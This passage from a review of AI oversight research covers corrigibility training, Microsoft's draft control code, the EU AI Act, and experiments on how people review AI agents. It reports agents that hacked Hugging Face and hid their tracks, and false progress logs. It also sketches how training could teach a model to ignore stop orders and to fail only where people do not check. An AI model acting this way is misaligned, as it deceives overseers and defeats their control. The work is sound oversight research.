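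Another argument for interfaces rests on accountability rather than catch rates. Ali Shah, who leads responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, said on the Oxford podcast that having somebody accountable for decisions that affect us is central to the "social covenant" between people. On this view, a bank that refuses a customer a loan owes that customer a person who took part in the decision and can answer for it, even if the software decides more accurately alone.

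The reply is that the person may be blamed for something they could not control. Laux cited the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, as the front of a car absorbs a crash and protects the passengers. His example was two Boeing crashes that people blamed on the pilots until they learned that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

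Langer and colleagues summarize an argument by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that a human overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. Responsibility requires enough knowledge of the situation and enough power over it. A company that appoints an overseer without providing either has made that person answerable only in name. This is a good reason to improve the interface if a person is going to provide oversight, but it does not follow that the answerable person has to be the one monitoring the system. A car manufacturer is answerable for faulty brakes without checking every journey, and an AI developer could be answerable for its model in the same way.

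Finally, training relies on human judgment, and poor tools make that judgment worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains on it. The model learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so the next user checks even less. The model might also learn which kinds of failure people are unlikely to check for, and limit its failures to those.

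Experiments show that flawed ratings can distort training, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop only as a possibility. They propose that developers check approvals against independent measures of how carefully people reviewed the work. A supporter of training might answer that developers increasingly use feedback from other models, which do not get tired. Mitchell and colleagues think this trend further weakens the human correction. Automated raters reduce the number of human judgments a developer needs, but someone still has to check whether the raters are right, and that person needs good tools.

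### Whether the choice is a real one

Few of these writers would devote all resources to training alone or interfaces alone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and logs are necessary but not sufficient, because users need critical skills to evaluate explanations, and heavy AI use may erode those skills. They also want employers to change schedules and incentives, because better interfaces cannot relieve the fatigue of an overlong session.

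In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the technical side of effective oversight includes both improving the model's reliability and designing interfaces and warnings. The interventions they list range from correcting a single output to retraining the system. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake therefore protects the current patient and also tells the developer what to fix.

On this view, training and interface design depend on each other, so there is no real choice between them. Developers need interfaces to collect sound judgments for training, and a model's traces are useless to users unless the model is well trained.

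Budgets are limited, and in the simplest case, spending on either training or interfaces makes spending on the other less valuable. If a model makes 100 errors, an interface that raises the share reviewers catch from 60% to 80% stops another 20. If training has already cut the errors to 50, the same improvement stops only another 10. Training and interfaces reinforce each other only when improving one makes the other work better, as when a model's honest account of its reasoning helps reviewers catch more errors, or a better rating screen lowers the next model's error rate.

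Looking for these links is therefore more useful for setting a budget than the claim that both training and interfaces matter. A team whose model writes false progress reports should fix the model before redesigning the screen that displays the reports. If raters cannot tell good answers from bad, the team should improve the rating tools before paying for more ratings.

### Training a model to accept correction

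Developers can directly help human overseers by training a model to accept correction and to stop when told, a property researchers call corrigibility. If a reviewer notices 80% of errors but the model follows only 90% of the resulting instructions to stop, oversight stops 72% of errors. Interface design mainly aims to increase the share of errors the reviewer notices, while corrigibility training aims to increase the share of instructions the model follows.

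Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is a detailed plan for such training and covers the models Microsoft builds itself. Under its Human Control Requirements, as described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not start pursuing goals of its own, give itself more access, hide traces of its actions from human auditors, or continue after its authorization expires. The Code ranks above the policies of the business running the model, which rank above the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the control requirements.

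The rule on traces matters as much for interfaces as the rule on stopping, because an interface can't show what an agent has hidden. In a Reuters interview carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman pointed to a case in July in which around 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks.

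A model must also abandon a task if finishing it would mean breaking the rules, and any violation counts as a failure. The reason for such a rule is easiest to see in terms of training scores. Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping when told. Training then pushes it to ignore the instruction. Now suppose that a violation also earns 0, but only if the scoring system detects it, which happens with probability *q*. Ignoring the instruction earns 1 − q on average. If obeying it earns *s*, training favors obedience only when

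s > 1 − q

If 70% of violations are detected, the reward for obeying has to exceed 0.3. This simplified illustration is not Microsoft's method, but it shows that training for correctability depends on catching violations during training and giving the model some reward for stopping.

A model told to stop can also go wrong by undoing work it has already done. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned test of whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the steps it has already completed. Moving the files back would be a further action that nobody had asked for.

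The Code states Microsoft's intentions but is not yet evidence of what training can achieve, because Microsoft had not trained its current models on it at publication. The company opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and expects a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The planned tests start with 15 behaviors, and InfoCom notes that the published examples are artificial conversations written with one of Microsoft's own models. A model that promises in conversation to stop may not do so during a real transfer.

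Correctability has drawbacks even if the training works. A model that always defers to users will defer when they are wrong, which loses some of the benefit of a model that is right more often than its reviewer. Microsoft accepts that its approach may make its models less general, autonomous or capable. Engineers can also enforce some of the same limits from outside, since a sandbox or a forced shutdown does not need the model's cooperation. The training matters most when outside limits are weak, for example when an agent holds passwords to other systems or has started jobs on other machines.

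### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires both investments for high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and medical diagnosis. Article 15, which covers the system itself, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make them appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later learning, a problem close to the loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

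Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. This oversight is aimed especially at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. The Act therefore treats human oversight as an addition to a sound system, not a substitute for one, but it does not specify how to divide a budget between improving the system and supporting oversight.

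The law also divides the work between companies. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor whose talk Langer and colleagues summarize, explains that the provider decides on the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or passes them on as instructions. Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Private users have no duty of oversight. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually can't retrain it, so it has to choose between buying a better product and giving its staff more time and training.

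Under the original timetable, these duties applied to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with final deadlines of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Only an amending law can change the dates, so companies have to follow the amended Act rather than the proposal.

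Laux attributed the push for delay to a lack of technical standards for how people should carry out the oversight. He also worried that, under such standards, a company might be able to prove it had instructed its overseer just by handing an employee two sheets of paper warning that errors and bias are bad. To find out whether the instructions worked, the company would have to test the employee afterwards, which is slower and more expensive.

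## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation and using AI advice

Bainbridge and Endsley did not provide a curve relating the catch rate to the machine's reliability, but experiments can supply parts of it. The experimenter sets how often the machine errs and what the screen shows, and knows the right answer in every case, so they can count each error that a participant lets through.

### How reliable an aid has to be

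The best-known number in this field comes from Wickens and Dixon, who estimated in 2007 that an aid with a reliability below 70%, meaning that fewer than 70% of its judgments are right, is more likely to hurt people's performance than help it. They looked at aids that judge whether something is there, such as a threat in a photograph or two aircraft on a collision course. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people using an imperfect aid with people working unaided from the same raw information. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

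The threshold is uncertain. Only 5 of the 16 studies found significant harm from an aid. When Rein and colleagues redid the analysis using the size of each effect, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group with similar tasks, and without those studies the line would not cross zero. The task also seems to matter a great deal. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people search an artificial display, while one that was right 80% of the time did not significantly help people operate simulated drones.

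People who ignore an unreliable aid should perform about as well as people without one. If people with the aid perform worse, they either followed it when they shouldn't have or were distracted by it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better without its advice.

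People also underuse good aids. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance, but the worst did not. Participants tended to give the advice too little weight, which hurt their performance least when the aid was poor, because poor advice deserved little weight.

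The closest result to the missing curve comes from Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), which pooled experiments in which people could check an aid's judgment against further information. People checked less as the aid became more accurate, with a slope of −0.52 after an alarm and −0.90 after an all-clear (a report that nothing was wrong). At a slope of −0.90, making all-clears 10 percentage points more accurate reduces checking by about 9 points.

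Suppose that 20% of all-clears are wrong, that people check half of all-clears, and that every check finds the error if there is one. Then 10% of all-clears are uncaught errors. If a better aid is wrong in only 10% of its all-clears, checking drops to 41% and uncaught errors fall to 5.9%. On these figures, the drop in checking is far too small to cancel the gain.

### When people stop watching

An early experiment suggests that automation complacency may depend more on how constant a machine's reliability is than on how high it is. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes, and the participants had to catch those the computer missed. For some participants, the computer consistently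 corrected either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes. The experimenters warned everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the steering and the fuel.

Participants with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with a steady computer did significantly worse from the second 10-minute block onward. The experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes of the two hours, but the participants who had used a steady computer still did not catch up.

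Among participants with a steady computer, the catch rate did not differ significantly between those whose computer handled 87.5% of the faults and those whose computer handled 56.25%. This counts against the idea that better automation makes people less watchful, although an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a difference. If the catch rate really was the same, the better computer was safer, because it left people two faults to catch in each block instead of seven.

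*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the published version of this research, covers 40 people and includes a variation in which watching the gauges was the only task. In that variation, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and steady reliability did no harm. Complacency in this setup therefore depended on having other tasks. A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code is in the same position as the participants who had other tasks.

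Checking less may even be sensible. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer and search for people in photographs, using two displays that they could not see at the same time. An aid that was right in 80 of 100 trials told them whether the photographs held a threat. Between the first and last quarter of the session, the share of alarms that students acted on without looking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of all-clears they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Their scores for finding threats barely changed, while their steering scores rose by 29%. Under the experiment's scoring, the students had moved their attention to where it earned more points, but the same behavior would be much harder to justify if a missed threat could kill someone.

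The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent the related tendency to follow a faulty aid. If so, telling people overseeing AI to be careful is a poor substitute for changing the model or the interface.

### Explanations, confidence displays and forced thinking

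The obvious way to change the interface is to add explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 online workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. One group worked without AI. Two groups immediately saw the AI's suggestions, the ingredients it had recognized, and estimates of how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar its flavor would be. One of these two groups also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure.

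Three more groups got the same explanations combined with cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments to make people think. One group chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could change their answer afterward. Another group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. The third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

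Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would tend to pick a less effective one. The designs also mostly helped people who like effortful thinking. And because the 30-second wait applies to every suggestion, right or wrong, people wait longer per error as the model improves. With an AI that errs 1% of the time, they would wait 50 minutes for each error, whether or not they then catch it.

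A more recent experiment suggests that some kinds of forcing require less effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Beforehand, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions about changing a key step, a third answered both sets, and a control group answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, and asking both sets brought no further benefit. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason to measure errors as well as opinions.

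Displaying an automated aid's confidence has a fairly poor record. The experiments in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* presented an aid's judgments as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a spatial display. In every format, the aid helped but people used it very inefficiently. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a nearby-aircraft alert with a "maybe" level as well as "yes" and "no". The extra level brought no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it sped up responses when the pilots' steering task was easy and slowed them down when the task was hard.

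Changing the kind of error an alert makes worked better. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, the plain yes-or-no alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts in 80 encounters. In their second, it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts. The error rate was 25% both times, but the pilots detected conflicts and steered better when the alert rarely missed a conflict, even though they complied with its alarms less readily. A designer can sometimes make this change by moving the alert's threshold, without training a better model.

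### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the typical spread between results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

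The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
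|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, but final accuracy differed by 21 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the reviewer's knowledge of the subject can matter as much as the model or the interface.

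A little arithmetic shows why a better AI tends to turn gains into losses. Suppose a person corrects a share *d* of the AI's errors but also spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. With an error rate of *p*, the person improves the result only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If the AI errs 27% of the time and the person corrects half of those errors, the person can wrongly change up to 18% of the AI's correct answers and still improve overall accuracy. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the limit is 0.5%, and few people overrule correct answers that rarely. When an approval prompt only lets the person block an action, the only harm they can add is blocking an action that should have gone ahead. But in more than 95% of the setups that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision.

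In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, the type of task made a significant difference, but explanations and displayed confidence did not. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or image, showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be due to chance. They therefore hoped that generative AI, which produces such content, would be more promising.

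Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some studies may be miscoded. Still, the pattern matches their earlier analysis of almost entirely different experiments.

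Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one also linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. That could be because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is better than they are, which raises performance without helping anyone catch its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as hypotheses to test, because experiments that share one feature often share others.

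### Professionals overseeing biased recommendations

Most laboratory participants are students or online workers, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

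About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions, strongly favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and which characteristics it favored, and the screen showed grades for each applicant's characteristics to explain the recommendation.

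The professionals followed both AIs equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from leading to discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because people could still override it to suit their preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

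The professionals gave the AI limited weight rather than obeying it blindly, but they gave a biased AI no less weight than a fair one. According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, people followed 55% of recommendations, while a coin toss between two applicants would agree with a clear recommendation half the time.

Participants also had little reason to do otherwise, since nobody paid them to be fair and the generic AI was more accurate, at about 92% against 85% for the fair one in the banking task. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an overseer has the information and the power to intervene but no incentive. Under those conditions, changing the model reduced gender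 bias, while a label and an explanation did not prevent it. However, every AI user saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have been worse without them.

### Judging how reliable an AI is

Lijo's calculation and Qi and Wang's model both depend on whether people know how often the AI errs. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how strongly people respond to errors they have seen. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

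People who had seen the tool fail more often bid less for a chance to use it, but only slightly. If the tool kept failing at the rate they had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, yet bids fell by only 6 cents across this 20-cent range. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so some may have doubted themselves more than the AI, and some may have disliked the gamble. Even so, the people who had seen the best tool undervalued it most, much as Bartlett and McCarley's participants underused good aids. Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference.

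People have more trouble noticing that an AI has gotten worse if it was more reliable to begin with. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid that looked for scratches on phone screens. The aid was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had declined. After 100 screens, it took a drop of about 2.5 points for half the participants to report a decline in the 75% aid, and about 4.6 points for the 90% aid.

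People with the 90% aid were slower to report a small decline than people with the 75% aid, but they were also much less likely to raise a false alarm, which suggests that the better aid did not dull their attention. According to the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when nothing had changed, compared with about 9% for the 90% aid. After a full 10-point drop, the chance was above 90% for both. However, participants knew that a decline was possible and checked every screen, conditions that favored noticing one.

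### The limits of short tasks

Laboratory studies often include warnings and checks of this kind. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments that told people the aid was imperfect or let them experience its errors in training. Schuler and Yang gave feedback after every trial, so their students could learn the consequences of unchecked acceptance. A reviewer who approves a silent defect at work may not hear about it for months, if ever, so has much less chance to learn.

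An experiment that lasts an hour or two also can't show skills fading or a user getting used to approval prompts over a year. Students and online workers have little at stake, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. None of these experiments compared the cost of a more reliable model with the cost of a better interface, so they don't show which would have been the better use of money.

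The most serious gap in this research is the limited evidence on rare errors. The machines in these experiments typically erred in 4% to 50% of cases, because participants must encounter enough errors for researchers to measure how many they catch. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could still cause harm when automation is at least 99% reliable, especially if it then failed completely, but the most reliable computer in their experiment handled only 87.5% of the faults.

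## Experiments with interfaces for checking AI agents

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single suggestion because the mistake may be anywhere in a long series of steps. For example, an agent can search the wrong page, miss a filter, and then calculate correctly from the wrong price. The trace should show the mistake, but the reader has to find the right line.

### Reviewing a finished web task

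Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code, partly so that researchers could study how people supervise such agents. According to the paper that introduced it, *Magentic-UI* (2025), users can edit the plan together with the agent, share the work with it, and rely on "action guards" around risky steps. The screen shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

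*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with this agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the original interface to run three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 supervised attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

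Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart when the browser had added only two. A clearer layout would have made the false entry easier to read but would not have corrected it.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured this problem in 96 recorded runs of other web agents. An average run had about 12 steps, but a person needed only about three of them to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, dead ends and failed clicks. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts overseeing an AI grader often checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

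For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had apparently met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

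Participants then judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each design.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the process, but a reasonable process can still include a badly executed step. The ranking of the designs is weakly supported, however, because each design came with its own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments out of 23. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with the flowchart, so they may have caught more errors because they looked longer.

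### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

The final interface combined the specification with the original trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted this. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

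Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used to pool experiments. The last part of its formula shrinks the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate effects:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the original interface, *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both, and *df* is the number of results minus 2. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, which the correction reduces to −0.65, a medium effect. Across all answers, both right and wrong, the effect on time was smaller, at −0.29.

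Accuracy rose from 73% with the original trace to 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18), or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from participants accepting right answers, since they rejected two with the original trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface.

Confidence changed more. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

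| Participant's judgment | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

The second row shows the most worrying result (g = 0.85). With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one. An employer could have used that difference, for instance by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident.

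The green check marks may be partly to blame. The interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the record was false, so the display could make the agent's mistake more convincing. If the check marks are part of the cause, part of the remedy is to improve the model.

All of these numbers are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the speed effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, and for accuracy from −0.52 to 0.94. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and its lower bound is 0.01. That calculation also treats every judgment as independent, although the same people made several. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the study could easily have missed a true difference in catch rate of 25 percentage points in either direction. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves,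 which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

A separate team found a similar pattern, which makes it more believable. *HANSEL* presents an interface that picks out the few web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the evidence highlighted. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary chat display that linked to the agent's sources, and both versions included the full log. With the new interface, the 14 participants reached correct answers in 130 seconds instead of 168, and their average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the new interface and 17 of 28 with the ordinary one. Across both experiments, people dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong answers using the new interfaces and 30 of 52 using the plainer displays,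 although combining the results is crude because the tasks and interfaces differed.

The time saved is still useful because review time is limited. Lijo's calculation implied that reviewers who can find errors faster should also miss fewer of them, but the participants in these two experiments seem to have benefited mostly by finishing their reviews sooner.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that making an agent's actions visible does not ensure effective oversight, and proposes organizing the display around the user's expectations for how the agent should carry out the task. This is similar to the list of requirements in Microsoft's final interface. Tests of such a design should measure how confident people are when they are wrong, because measuring only speed and satisfaction would make it look like a clear success.

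### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Reviewing a finished task comes too late if the agent has already given away personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent during a task. They built websites that each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two adults did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. One side of the screen showed the agent's plan in text and the other showed its actions. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

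People avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising an AI agent than when working alone. Avoidance didn't differ for four patterns, and people avoided the other two less often when supervising. But when asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, participants answered "no" more often when supervising (66% of the time) than when working alone (59%).

These participants could avoid more traps while noticing fewer of them because they often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping early is reasonable on a website designed to trick its visitors, but on an honest website it would lead people to stop tasks that were safe to finish. The experiment could not count those mistakes because every site contained a trap.

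Operator also deserves some of the credit. Tang and colleagues chose it as the most robust of six agents they had tested on the same sites. Working without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. In the supervised tasks, people avoided each of those 11 patterns more than 90% of the time. They did worse on the five where Operator had stopped to ask:

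| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the individual rows are unreliable. Together, though, they suggest a limit to what a developer can achieve by training an agent to ask a person to decide. Most of the remaining failures came at points where a cautious agent hands over the decision, and the person may then approve the wrong thing.

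The supervisors' attention had narrowed to the path the agent chose. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the two halves of the screen, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues recommend putting the agent's reasons on the web page, next to the item they concern. That might well help, but they tested only one supervision screen, so they cannot tell how much of the problem came from its layout.

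### Silent defects in code

Researchers can measure oversight more exactly with code, because they can plant a known defect and see whether people remove it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and two failed the checks, which produced a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

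One task was to add up each member's charges while allowing for refunds and cancellations. The planted defect made the code treat a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the total should be zero, but the defective code gives $40. If a member pays $40 and a separate $15 charge is cancelled, the code correctly gives $40. A programmer who tests only the cancellation would therefore miss the defect, even though the test is relevant to the task.

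Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest defect, which was in code that merged overlapping class times. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made some check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 cases these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases participants tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. Participants did not realize what the evidence meant in five cases and recognized the defect in the other 30. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and two more in other ways.

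Participants could not reliably tell whether their checking had worked. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would be a weak safeguard.

Asking participants about their effort worked somewhat better. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. People used the scale differently, so the rating was useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Time was also informative. Participants took 10.8 minutes when they fixed a defect and 5.8 when they missed one, though part of that gap must be time spent on the repair. Eye tracking and a heart-rate watch did not reliably show who was really checking.

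Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

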